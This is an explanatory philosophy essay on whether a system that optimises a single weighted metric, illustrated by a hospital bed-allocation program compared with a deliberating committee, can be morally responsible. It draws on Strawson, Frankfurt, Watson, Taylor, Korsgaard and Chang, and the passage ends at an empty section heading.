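# Can a system that optimises a single metric be held responsible for its choices? The comparison with agents that can revise their values

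## Two kinds of chooser, and what holding one responsible means

Someone is morally responsible for an act when other people may properly praise or blame them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, most philosophical work on the subject belonged to the debate about free will until fairly recently, and it nearly always concerned adult human beings. Programs that ration medical care, and companies that run themselves by a single figure such as profit, raise a separate doubt because they seem only to maximise one number, which somebody else usually picked. A person weighs several things she cares about, some of them part of how she sees herself, and she may come to care about other things instead. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference determines who can be responsible for a choice.

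Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Under plan A, the bed goes to the patient with the better prospects. Under plan B, it goes to the patient who has waited longer but has worse prospects. The staff score both plans from 0 to 1. Plan A gets 0.80 for expected survival and 0.40 for fairness, while plan B gets 0.60 and 0.70. Nobody disputes the scores, but the hospital could use them to choose in two ways. It could run a program that multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results and picks the plan with the higher total. Or it could convene a committee whose members argue about what the hospital stands for and may change their minds about it.

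With a weight of 0.7 on survival and 0.3 on fairness, plan A scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68 and plan B scores 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.63, so the program picks plan A. Different weights could lead it to pick plan B.

| Weights (survival / fairness) | Plan A | Plan B | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | tie |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.63 | A |

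Plan A leads by 0.20 on survival and plan B by 0.30 on fairness. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 make a point of survival worth exactly one and a half points of fairness, so the two leads cancel. Put any more weight on survival and plan A wins; put any less and plan B does. Whoever typed in the weights has therefore made the trade-off already, perhaps months earlier and with no particular patient in view. (Equal scores need not mean equal value, and philosophers probe that with the small-improvement test, in which they make one option slightly better and see whether it now wins.)

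The program's weighted sum is an *objective function*, a rule that gives every option or outcome one number, which a system tries to make as large (or as small) as possible. An *optimiser* is a system that chooses whatever scores best on its objective function. Combining several aims into one number is called *scalarisation*, and it works the same way however many aims there are. The hospital could add cost, age, waiting time and the family's wishes, with a weight for each, and the program would still compare totals. Taking many values into account is therefore a weak defence of such a system, because a person fixed their relative weights beforehand.

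A committee member might object that the founders built this hospital for people whom other hospitals turned away, and that sorting patients by prognosis would make it a different place. She is appealing to an *identity-linked value*, one that an agent could not abandon without changing who it takes itself to be. The hospital could give her value a weight too, but part of the dispute is whether that weight would capture what she meant.

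### One aim, and aims that cannot change

The program has two features that are easy to confuse. A single number settles its choice, and nothing in the program can change how it calculates that number. Either feature can occur without the other. A woman who devotes herself entirely to one cause until she is fifty, and then to another, has only one aim at a time but is able to change it. A clerk who works through a list of unranked duties and cannot question whether they are the right ones has many aims and can't change any of them. The same is true of a program that checks each case against five separate rules and calls a doctor when they conflict.

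Criticism of optimisers often concerns only one of two features, either that they have a single aim or that they cannot revise it. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, discusses a design by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a machine whose sole objective is to satisfy human preferences about the future. Arvan objects that people deliberate differently, weighing "an unruly plurality of moral values", such as care, fairness and loyalty, against each other. This is an objection to the single aim. Russell's machine would start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn from their behaviour, so much about it would change with experience, but it could never come to doubt that satisfying preferences was worth doing. Someone who objects to that is objecting to the machine's inability to revise its aim.

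It also matters who can make the change. The hospital's staff can reset the program's weights whenever they like, but that makes the hospital able to revise its priorities and leaves the program no more able to revise its own. Committee members differ from the program because they can revise their own values, though they are not completely free to do so. Values tied to identity are presumably among the hardest to give up, and if a member could drop one at will, we would doubt that it was ever part of who she was.

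### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the program, set at 0.7 and 0.3, picks plan A, and the patient who would have had the bed under plan B dies. Suppose instead that the committee picks plan A after an evening's argument, and the same patient dies. Whether the program is responsible for his death in the first case, and the committee in the second, depends on which sense of "responsible" we mean.

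*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts with causal responsibility, which requires only being *a* cause of the outcome. The paper counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. One such set contains the two patients, the single bed, the scores, the program's calculation and the hospital's practice of following it. Without the calculation, the other conditions no longer guarantee plan A. So the program is a cause of the death, the committee is a cause in its version of the story, and the shortage of beds is a cause in both. Being a cause is not enough to establish blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect, and it may still be wrong to blame him.

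Legal liability is nearly as easy to settle, at least for now. Porter and colleagues write that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so no court can convict the program or order it to pay. Institutions are legal persons, so in common-law countries the family could sue the hospital for negligence if they could show that it owed the patient a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a harm within the duty's scope. Criminal charges against committee members would normally require a guilty state of mind (intention, recklessness or knowledge) as well as the conduct itself. But legal liability does not closely track moral fault. Employers can be liable for the wrongs of their employees, and some regulatory offences require no guilty mind, so a judgment against the hospital would not settle whether anyone deserved blame.

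Moral responsibility is harder to judge. Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) divides it into the three conceptions named in its title. In his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability its judgement, and accountability its regard for others, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

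An act is *attributable* to an agent when it expresses the agent's own character or values. Plan A seems clearly attributable to the committee, because its members argued about what the hospital stands for and the plan reflects their conclusion, though one can dispute whether the character it expresses belongs to the committee or only to the people in it. It is unclear whether plan A is attributable to the program. The plan follows from weights that are part of the program, much as a generous act follows from a generous disposition. But an administrator chose those weights, and it is at least as natural to read the plan as a sign of her priorities. Their outside origin can't settle the question by itself, since children also get values from parents and teachers.

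*Answerability* is the sense in which others can properly ask an agent to justify what it did. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same title, holds that people are answerable for whatever reflects their evaluative judgements, including their deliberate acts, most of their attitudes and many of their oversights. They are not answerable for their height, so "Why are you so short?" could at most be a request for an explanation. The dead patient's family can properly ask the committee's members to justify plan A. If they ask the program, the printout shows 0.68 against 0.63, which explains the choice. If they then ask why survival should count for 0.7, nothing in the program bears on the question, and they will have to ask the administrator. On Smith's account, the program is not answerable because it makes no judgement,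 reflective or not, that one thing counts in favour of another. Its lack of reflection is not enough to rule out answerability, since Smith allows that people answer for judgements they have never consciously considered. Whether a more elaborate system could make such judgements is a further question. A fluent printout defending the 0.7 would not settle it, since a system might produce the defence by a process that had no part in the choice.

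*Accountability* makes an agent a proper target of blame, sanction or demands for repair. Porter and colleagues require that the act be the agent's own and voluntary, and that the agent fall short of a moral duty or a standard of care. The committee's members can meet both requirements, and they are to blame if they never opened the second patient's file. If they took every care and plan A was defensible, they did nothing blameworthy, but they are still the sort of agents one can blame. Porter and colleagues extend accountability to institutions only because institutions consist of people, and they exclude AI systems altogether.

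We can judge the program's choice wrong without blaming the program. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. Semler argues that artificial systems could in principle be either kind, but that existing ones are neither because they lack mental states and moral understanding. Most people may make a similar distinction. Arvan cites a 2021 study by Kneer and Stuart in which people tended to call the acts of unsophisticated AI wrong, but to reserve blame for systems that can understand what others are thinking.

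Smith denies that Shoemaker has found three kinds of responsibility. One of his examples is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks that her care reflects who she is, but that it would be pointless to demand a justification for it. He concludes that she is responsible only in the sense of attributability. Smith replies that the mother probably does have reasons, which come from the years she and her son shared; a woman who had given the boy up at birth would hardly feel the same. Smith admits to seeing no rational way to settle such cases. Smith also regards accountability as simply answerability in situations where the agent has broken an obligation to someone. If Shoemaker is right, a machine might be responsible in one sense but not the others, whereas if Smith is right, its responsibility depends entirely on whether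 one can sensibly ask it to justify itself.

### Control and knowledge

Theories of moral responsibility commonly set two conditions. Arvan calls them the *control condition*, under which the agent must have free will or be able to choose whether to act, and the *epistemic condition*, under which the agent must be aware of the act's moral implications. Porter and colleagues use a more forgiving epistemic standard, under which the agent must not have acted in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Neither wording neatly fits the committee that left a file unopened. Its members didn't know what plan A would do to the second patient, but they could have found out in five minutes, and most people would blame them for not checking.

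The program does have a kind of control, since it would have picked plan B if the weights had been 0.5 and 0.5. Some philosophers once hoped to explain the ability to do otherwise with a similar conditional, on which a person could have acted differently if she would have done so had she chosen to. The usual objection is that a person with a compulsion would have refrained if she had chosen to, but could not choose to. The program seems to be in the same position, because it cannot pick plan B while the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

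Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems because such systems "cannot choose not to act as they do". That reason is not enough on its own. If determinism is true, earlier causes made the committee's vote inevitable as well. And in 1969 Harry Frankfurt offered a case meant to show that people can be responsible for an act even if they had no alternative. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and will interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones never wavers, acts for his own reasons, and seems responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Critics reply that the story either tacitly assumes determinism or leaves Jones an alternative after all. But if Frankfurt is even roughly right, responsibility depends on how the act came about, so the case against holding the program responsible has to concern its relation to its own weights, not merely the inevitability of its output.

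The political philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible, which Dai (2024) applies to AI in *Beyond Personhood*. The agent must face a choice between good and bad, or right and wrong; it must have the understanding and evidence to judge the options; and it must have the control needed to choose between them. The program meets the first condition because it faces such a choice over the bed, but it does not meet the second, because it treats the 0.40 for fairness as a number like any other. List and Pettit count even a simple robot as an agent, so on their view a system can be an agent without being one that others can hold responsible. Dai's own doubt is that a system might represent complex moral judgements yet lack the control to act on them. If the program does not meet all three conditions and the administrator could not have foreseen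 the death, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should answer although nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

### Blame as resentment and indignation

Some defenders of blame and punishment have justified them as useful ways of regulating behaviour. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1963) thought that this left out something vital, which he looked for in the feelings of people who deal with one another. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you will not resent the accident. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar feelings *reactive attitudes* because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show us. Indignation is resentment on someone else's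 behalf, and guilt is a related attitude directed at oneself. All of these attitudes rest on a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of regard.

Two kinds of plea can dispel resentment. The committee might tell the family that the file was missing, or that it had no other bed. If true, these are *excuses*, which show that the members did not disregard the patient but leave them just as open to blame on another occasion. Other pleas are about the agent, such as that he is only a child or that he is deluded. These are *exemptions* (both terms are the philosopher Gary Watson's). They give us reason to drop the demand for regard and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. Strawson wrote that if you see a person wholly in this way, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

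Most people would readily take the objective attitude to the hospital's program. They would check the weights and reset them, and a relative who swore at the screen would probably feel foolish afterwards. But this doesn't prove that the program can't be held responsible. Strawson pointed out that we can take the same attitude towards normal adults, for reasons of policy or as relief from the strain of involvement, though not for long. He was also writing about human beings whom illness or immaturity sets apart from ordinary relationships, and he gave no test for things that were never candidates for such relationships.

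Watson read Strawson as explaining what it is to be responsible through our practice of holding people responsible, rather than the reverse. The worry is that a community's habits of blame would then be beyond criticism, so that allocation programs would become responsible if families came to resent them in earnest. R. Jay Wallace, who works in Strawson's tradition, avoids that result by adding norms of fairness, so that a community can be wrong about whom it blames. The question then becomes whether it would be fair to demand regard from the program, which again depends on what the program is able to do.

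### The main views

For Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, a responsible agent is one whose future conduct praise, blame, reward or punishment can alter. For Strawson's followers, it is one from whom we can sensibly demand good will, and whom we can sensibly resent for withholding it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the act come from a process that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. Frankfurt, Watson and Charles Taylor have each defended a version of the idea that people are responsible for what comes from their deeper selves, meaning the desires and values they endorse. Susan Wolf adds that a responsible person must also be able to form her values in the light of what is true and good. Smith holds that being responsible means being open to demands for justification. Dai recommends an understanding of agency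 on which AI systems are not agents, and their behaviour is the outcome of political processes among people. Semler thinks an artificial system with the right capacities could be fully responsible even without conscious experience. Derk Pereboom, a sceptic, holds that nobody deserves blame in the ordinary sense, though he would keep some blaming practices to protect victims, mend relationships and form character.

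## Responsibility as answering for one's own values

The hospital's program has no way to assess whether survival should count for 0.7. Several philosophers who disagree about much else would say that this is why it cannot be responsible for picking plan A. People have motives, as the program perhaps does in some thin sense, but they also take a stand on which of their motives they should act on, and they answer for that stand. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) and Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976) started this line of thought. Watson (1982) collected both essays in *Free Will*.

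### The agent who does not care which desire wins

Frankfurt begins with the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire, and if she also wants to stop wanting cigarettes, she has a *second-order desire*. Someone can have a second-order desire without wanting to behave differently. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving, to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to move them to act. He calls this a *second-order volition*, and he thinks that only beings who have such volitions are persons.

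An agent with desires but no second-order volitions is a *wanton*. Frankfurt puts animals and very young children in this class, and perhaps some adults. A wanton can work out how to get what it wants and delay one satisfaction for the sake of another, but it never considers which of its desires it would like to act on. Frankfurt compares two men who have the same addiction and always give in to it. One hates his craving and tries everything he can to resist it, so when he gives in, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. The other is a wanton. He may want the drug and also want to avoid it, but he doesn't care which desire prevails, so neither outcome is a win or a loss for him.

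Later in the essay, Frankfurt also describes an addict who is delighted with his addiction. He would take the drug whatever he thought of his craving, so his will is not free. Frankfurt still holds him responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own.

If the hospital's program has anything like desires, it is a rational wanton. When the two plans tie, the program needs a further rule to pick one, such as alphabetical order, and it has no stake in which plan is chosen. A committee member who wanted the choice to be based on fairness would have lost if it were based on survival instead.

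Frankfurt allows second-order volitions to be capricious and to have no moral basis, so a thief who is glad to be greedy meets his condition as easily as a saint does. That suits a theory of responsibility, which has to cover people with bad values. But his account leaves unclear why a desire about a desire should have more authority than the desire it is about.

### Valuing something and merely wanting it

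In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) looked for that authority in a different kind of motive. What someone "most wants" may be what she desires most strongly or what she thinks most worth having, and the two can differ. For example, a mother feels a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Both feel these desires even though they see no good in the acts, not even a little that other considerations outweigh.

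Watson explains the point with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. An agent gives each possible outcome an initial value, uses the probabilities to work out the expected desirability of each act, and performs the act that scores highest. Reason only does the computing on a view that Watson traces to Hume, but on a view he traces to Plato it also sets the initial values, because judging something good is itself a source of motivation. Watson agrees with Plato that some of our motives come from our judgement of what is good, while others, such as hunger and rage, arise and persist whatever we judge. We can also value things because of our appetites; eating, for example, would lose much of its appeal if nobody ever got hungry. An act is unfree when motives that are independent of someone's judgement keep her from doing what she most values.

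The program fits the Humean picture completely, since it does the computing and an administrator supplied the values. Its totals both rank the plans and trigger the choice, two functions that Watson separates. The program therefore cannot rank plan B higher and pick plan A, as a weak-willed doctor might. A hospital could well see that as an advantage, but it also means that the program has no standpoint from which it could judge its own objective function as the mother judges her urge, as a strong pull towards something with no merit.

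### Taylor's argument

Taylor accepts that persons evaluate their desires, but he thinks they do so in two very different ways. In *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Meijer (2018) traces this idea through forty years of Taylor's work, starting with *Responsibility for Self*, which Taylor soon revised as *What Is Human Agency?* (1977).

A hungry holidaymaker can eat now, or swim first and eat afterwards. She decides to wait because that way she gets both. Taylor calls someone who evaluates desires only in this way a *simple weigher*. A simple weigher reflects and can resist an immediate desire. But for her, wanting something is enough to make it good, and she gives up one thing she wants only when circumstances stop her having it along with something she wants more. A *strong evaluator* also judges desires as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. He may refuse to run from danger because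 it would be cowardly, even if running wouldn't deprive him of anything else he wants. No change in circumstances would let him both give in to his fear and be brave, because resisting such impulses is part of being brave.

Taylor argues against treating baseness as just a large negative quantity in a sum of satisfactions. He says that words like "noble" and "base" get their sense from each other. Nobody could understand courage without knowing what cowardice is, much as nobody could have the idea of red without other colours to contrast it with. The pleasures of lunch and swimming are independent, and a person might know one for years before discovering the other. Taylor also imagines overeating and seeing the struggle as one between dignity and degradation. A friend tries to persuade him to see it as a matter of cholesterol, weight and being able to climb the stairs, all of which he could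 define without mentioning his eating habits. The friend's description leaves only quantities of satisfaction to compare. Taylor thinks that one description may be truer to his situation than the other, and that the friend cannot simply assume it is the health description. He suspects that even the toughest utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the satisfaction they produce) admires clear-eyed calculation as a higher way to live than comfortable illusion, which is itself a qualitative judgement. He admits that this does not settle the dispute.

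Taylor's distinction between two kinds of reflection concerns what an agent means by ranking one thing above another, and what the agent could say in support of the ranking. Taylor himself says that the difference need not involve calculation. The distinction also does not show that a program must behave differently from a brave man. Engineers could penalise cowardly acts so heavily that their program never chose one, and an observer who saw only the choices might be unable to tell the program from the man.

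Taylor thinks that evaluations are *articulations*, attempts to put into words a sense of what matters that starts out vague. An articulation can be more or less faithful to that sense, whereas if an evaluation were only an amount of desire, a person could hardly be wrong about anything but its strength. An unfaithful articulation is a worse error than mistaking a truck for a car, because the words we use for our motives partly shape them. An overeater who keeps telling himself that he is degraded will come to feel differently about cake. In Taylor's later writings, as Meijer shows, a person who makes a strong evaluation also claims to track something real outside herself, and others can criticise her for getting it wrong.

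Any attempt to articulate what matters can get it wrong, so none is final. A person can question even the values by which she judges everything else, asking whether she has understood them properly. She has no more basic standard to check them against, so she can only go back to the unclear sense she was trying to express, listen to what others make of it, and try again. Taylor concludes that people are responsible for their evaluations as well as for living up to them. Within limits, a person can always re-examine her values, so we can hold it against her if she lives by a cruel or shallow outlook she has never questioned.

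### Sartre's student

It seems we could reach the same conclusion more quickly by arguing that we are responsible for our values because we chose them. Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism is a Humanism*, describes a student who asked him for advice during the war. According to LitCharts' summary, the Germans had killed the student's brother in 1940, and his father had later abandoned the family to collaborate with them. His mother's only comfort was her remaining son. He could stay with her or leave to fight with the Free French. Sartre thought that no moral code could settle the question, so the student had to choose. He did not regard such a choice as a whim. In a passage that Lumen Learning reprints, he calls the free commitment absolute but adds that people of any period can understand it.

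Taylor thinks the story proves the opposite of what Sartre wanted. The student is in agony because his mother and his country both have a claim on him that he did not invent. If he had created these claims by choosing them, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring that one of them no longer held, and he could just as easily create a serious dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream.

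A defender of Sartre might answer that the student's choice came earlier, when he made himself the sort of person for whom mothers and countries matter. A second example of Taylor's bears on this. Suppose the student's mother is ill, he has no rival duty, and he could either stay with her or take a holiday on the Riviera. If choice creates all values, neither course is dutiful or selfish until he chooses. He may think about the two for a while and then find himself packing, but that is hardly choosing. Or, as he thinks, he may become steadily surer that he owes it to her to stay. In that case he has come to see an obligation that he did not create. Taylor allows that someone may have to simply pick one of two strong values when nothing ranks them, which resembles what other philosophers call commitment in hard choices. But he rejects the idea that we could come to have those values in the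 first place by simply picking them. In 1994 he even said that "evaluation" had been the wrong word, and Meijer connects his regret with the word's suggestion that we make our values up.

Taylor's objection also applies to the administrator. Suppose she entered 0.7 because the software required some number. If choice creates values, she gave survival its importance by entering it, and there is nothing more to ask. On Taylor's theory, both patients already had claims on the hospital before the administrator entered a number, and she can be at fault for ignoring them.

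### Practical identity

Christine Korsgaard connects values with identity but, unlike Taylor, does not suppose that values exist apart from us. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues that a self-conscious being can step back from any impulse and ask whether to treat it as a reason. To answer, the agent needs a *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being someone's mother or being a nurse. These identities give people reasons and also rule out some actions. A nurse who falsified a chart to get home early would be betraying what she takes herself to be. She could give up nursing, and most practical identities are optional in this way, but Korsgaard thinks nobody could act for reasons without having at least one. She then argues that anyone who understands this has to value her own humanity, and in the end other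 people's.

G. A. Cohen replied that a Mafioso can have a practical identity too, including a code of honour that requires him to do terrible things. His example is a much bigger problem for an account of what people ought to do than for an account of who is responsible, since we would want to count the Mafioso as responsible.

Taylor also ties identity to evaluation. In Due Course's *Charles Taylor* explains his view that no list of facts about my body, origins or abilities would establish who I am, because these enter my identity only through how I take them up. An example of Meijer's shows how values tied to identity differ from tastes. If I preferred vanilla ice cream yesterday and prefer strawberry today, yesterday's preference no longer matters to me. If I woke up and no longer cared whether people drowned, I could not dismiss the change as easily, and anyone who knew me would be frightened.

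### The program and the committee

If the hospital gave a weight to the value held by the committee member who opposed sorting patients by prognosis, the program would trade that value against survival at a constant rate, which is the trade she objected to. Her colleagues can still argue with her. One might say that the founders took in rejected patients because other hospitals were letting them die, so the policy that saves the most lives is truer to their purpose. She might come to agree, or she might explain why he has misunderstood the founders. Either way, they are arguing about how best to understand something they both care about. A critic can change the program's weight from 0.7 to 0.5, but the program cannot recognise that 0.7 was a misreading of anything.

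Committees do not always choose like this. If the members vote for 0.7 because they want to go home, they have behaved like simple weighers, or worse. We would still hold them responsible, because they could have considered what the number meant and were at fault for not doing so.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew a similar contrast in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) between deciding, a computation that one can in principle program, and choosing, which requires judgement. In these terms the program decides and the committee chooses. Weizenbaum also thought we should not hand some tasks to computers even if they could perform them. A sceptic will ask how judgement differs from a very elaborate computation. Taylor's argument suggests the difference is that someone with judgement can come to regard her own standard as mistaken without waiting for another person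 to replace it.

Some writers think that the program lacks something more basic. Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, points out that a person's knowledge of where a chair is involves her interest in sitting on it or not walking into it. He argues that present-day AI systems have no such involvement in what they know, and that nobody can punish an agent that has no interest of its own in the world. He leaves open whether people could one day build systems closer to us. Laitinen (2008), in *Personhood as strongly valued*, defends Taylor's view of persons and goes further, holding that machines could become persons only by first becoming living beings. If that is right, rearranging the program's weights would not make it a strong evaluator. But this depends on a further claim about life, which does not follow from the contrast between weighing and evaluating.

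### What makes the higher value one's own

Suppose the hospital's engineers add a second program that adjusts the first program's weights every month to reduce complaints. The 0.7 is no longer fixed, and there is now a higher standard for setting it. Yet this seems to bring the system no closer to being responsible, because the new standard is as unexamined as the old one.

Watson raises the same difficulty for Frankfurt. A second-order desire is only another desire. If my first desire needs endorsement before it counts as my own, the endorsement seems to need endorsing too, and so on without end. If the endorsement doesn't need endorsing, it is hard to see why the first desire did. Somebody might be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings, in which case Frankfurt's theory has only moved wantonness up a level.

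Frankfurt had seen that there was no limit to the possible orders of desire. He answered that someone who commits herself decisively to a desire ends the series, and that her stopping point need not be arbitrary. In later work he compared her to a person checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once she has no reason to expect a different result. The comparison is helpful, but the person who stops checking relies on her belief that she has the right answer, and such a belief is closer to what Watson means by valuing than to another desire.

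Watson's account therefore handles the regress better. If I think something is good, I have already taken a position on it, so I do not also need to want to think it good. But Watson acknowledges that his theory also has difficulty with implanted values. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, for example, might wholeheartedly endorse the desires that their rulers gave them.

Taylor ends the regress outside the agent, with the question of whether the value is correct. This works only if there is something for a value to be correct about. Meijer discusses Paul Johnston's objection that a person could reject the very idea of correct judgements about human action and still have preferences, form intentions and make choices. She might regard all her aims as dispositions she happened to acquire. Meijer replies that Johnston takes for granted the picture of evaluation that Taylor is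 attacking, and quotes Taylor asking whether anyone would be content to lose her concern about torture as she might lose a taste for ice cream. Few people would be, but this shows how such values feel to those who have them and is weak evidence that anything independent of us makes them true. Meijer describes Taylor's views on this as highly tentative.

Holding someone responsible may not require settling whether values exist independently of human beings. When the dead patient's family ask the committee to defend plan A, the members have to accept that their defence could be wrong and be able to change their minds if it is. They can do both without answering that question.

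### People who never evaluate strongly

Owen Flanagan objects that Taylor treats an unusually reflective kind of person as typical. In *Self Expressions* (1996) he denies that the capacity for strong evaluation is a necessary feature of persons. Normal people often just act on their desires, and even the most high-minded plan their holidays much as a simple weigher would. A farmhand may never describe a desire as noble or base, but if he steals from a neighbour we will blame him as readily as we would blame a philosopher. Oxford University Press's *Gary Watson* presents students with a similar worry about Watson, that his account of free agency may require too much of children and people with Alzheimer's disease.

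Meijer brings together several replies from Taylor's defenders. Ruth Abbey points out that Taylor never said every choice involves strong evaluation. Nicholas Smith says Flanagan takes too narrow a view of what counts as strong evaluation, since questions of style or dignity can involve judgements of worth as much as moral questions do. Meijer adds that the simple weigher is a hypothetical figure Taylor uses to show what human life would be like without such judgements. *Human agents as strong evaluators*, another chapter by Laitinen, describes being wholly outside strong evaluation as a pathological state.

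These replies probably show that the farmhand can still be held responsible. If he would be ashamed to be caught, or despises a man who cheats his friends, he is a strong evaluator whether or not he has the words for it. Smith's account of answerability allows for this, since it holds people answerable for judgements they have never consciously considered. However, Taylor has to give up part of his account, because he described the strong evaluator as someone with a language for saying why one thing is higher than another, and fluency now looks like a poor guide to who is responsible.

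The replies also make it hard to test the claim that simple weighers are not responsible. If nobody is a simple weigher, ordinary life contains no test cases. The nearest real examples are machines like the hospital's program, which differ from us in so many other ways that we might be reluctant to blame them for a different reason.

Watson's reaction to a television documentary about an American Nazi counts against this view. He loathed the man and would gladly have seen him dead. He did not think one could argue with him about morality, and found him all the more detestable for that. Watson admits to a tension between thinking that responsible people must be open to moral criticism and thinking that an evil character deserves blame more than anything else does. If his loathing was a form of blame, then people can be proper targets of blame even when they no longer listen to challenges to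 their values. One could say that the Nazi still has the capacity to question himself and refuses to use it, but Watson's reaction did not seem to depend on that.

Taylor's argument is therefore more convincing about answerability than about accountability. We cannot sensibly ask an agent to justify its values unless it can regard them as mistaken, which is different from finding them outweighed or having someone else reset them. Even a person with a single aim can meet this requirement if she can come to see the aim as unworthy of her.

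## Choices that no single score can settle

An agent that can question its values may still be unable to decide what to do on the basis of them. Suppose the members of the hospital's committee have read both files and argued for an evening. They agree about the facts and can find no mistake in one another's understanding of survival or fairness, but they still don't think either plan is better. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks it is often wrong to conclude in such cases that the options are equally good and that one could toss a coin. She thinks people partly make themselves who they are by how they respond to these choices.

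In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) calls a choice hard when one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in other relevant respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Even a choice between two desserts can be hard in this sense. Cutting off your arm to save your life is dreadful, but it isn't a hard choice in this sense if you have no doubt that it is the better option.

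### A small improvement

The small-improvement test works because, if two options are equal, slightly improving one must make it better than the other. Chang imagines a diner who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and thinks neither is tastier. Whipped cream is then added to the pie, which improves it. If the diner still doesn't think the pie tastes better than the sorbet, the original pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. Chang cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter (2016) suggesting that people do make such judgements.

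With weights of 0.6 for survival and 0.4 for fairness, the hospital's program scores both plans at 0.64. Suppose a new drug raises expected survival under plan A from 0.80 to 0.81 and leaves its fairness at 0.40. Plan A now scores 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.646, so the program picks it. A gain of 0.0001 would have had the same effect. The committee's members can agree that the drug improves plan A and still not think plan A is better than plan B.

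Scoring each plan with a single number cannot reproduce the committee's judgements. If neither original plan is better, plans A and B must have the same score. Improved plan A must score higher than A, and therefore higher than B, but the committee denies that it is better than B. The committee's judgements violate what economists call *completeness*, the assumption that, of any two options, either one is better or the two are equal.

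The test rules out equality but does not explain why the choice is hard. Chang rejects three explanations. The first is ignorance, but the diner knows everything relevant, since all that matters is how the desserts taste to her now. The second is that the values have no common unit, but a lifetime's achievement is plainly better than a slice of pie even though nobody has a unit for comparing them. The third is that the options cannot be compared at all, as Joseph Raz concluded from cases like these. Chang replies that people sometimes choose rationally between careers or places to live when the choice is hard in this way, and she does not see how they could if no comparison were possible.

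Her own explanation is that the options are *on a par*, meaning that their values differ by some amount but the difference favours neither. If one option were better, the difference would favour it, and if they were equally good, the difference would be zero. Parity typically occurs when two options are very different in kind but similar in overall value. When their overall values are far apart, one option is better, as a generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet. Likewise, the whole committee might choose plan A if it offered near-certain survival. Parity also differs from equality because plan B can be on a par with both versions of plan A even though one version is better than the other.

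### Committing and drifting

Chang thinks the usual theories of rational choice leave out one way people can respond to parity. Most reasons are what she calls *given reasons*, which do not depend on our will. When these are on a par, a person can *commit* to some feature of one option and so create, by her own will, a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the financial security of a legal career, which gives her more reason to be a lawyer. Another person with the same given reasons could commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and have more reason to be a philosopher.

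The committee member who thinks the hospital exists for people whom others turned away could commit to that purpose and so gain a further reason for plan B. Unlike a promise, her commitment would not need anyone else to accept it, and she could later withdraw it. But it could not override given reasons, which on Chang's view limit the reasons we can create. Chang says that Kantians such as Korsgaard, who make the will the only source of practical reasons, struggle to explain why we cannot create a reason to murder by willing it.

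A person may also *drift*, choosing intentionally but without putting herself behind anything, as when someone becomes a lawyer because it will please her parents. Chang regards drifting as rational, since it goes against no given reason, and distinguishes both responses from *picking*, the arbitrary selection that is appropriate between equally good options. In a later chapter, *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that how the options compare in a hard choice never makes it permissible to toss a coin, though other considerations, such as saving time, might.

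The committee might choose plan A because its members have committed to saving the patient with the better prospects, because it is late and the chair seems to want plan A, or because the coin landed heads. The same patient gets the bed each time. If the members committed, the choice expresses something they stand for, so it is attributable to them in a fuller sense. But they are also responsible if they drifted, just as they would be if they had voted for a weight of 0.7 so they could go home. Responsibility may therefore require the ability to commit, but it can't require that they actually did.

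It is harder to see why drifting is rational if tossing a coin is not. A drifter who follows the chair has no better reason to choose plan A than someone who tosses a coin, and the coin at least gives both patients an equal chance. Chang could allow a lottery for that reason, since its fairness is separate from how the plans compare. But if a lottery is acceptable, a hospital can handle hard choices responsibly without committing to either plan.

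### Why an optimiser finds no choice hard

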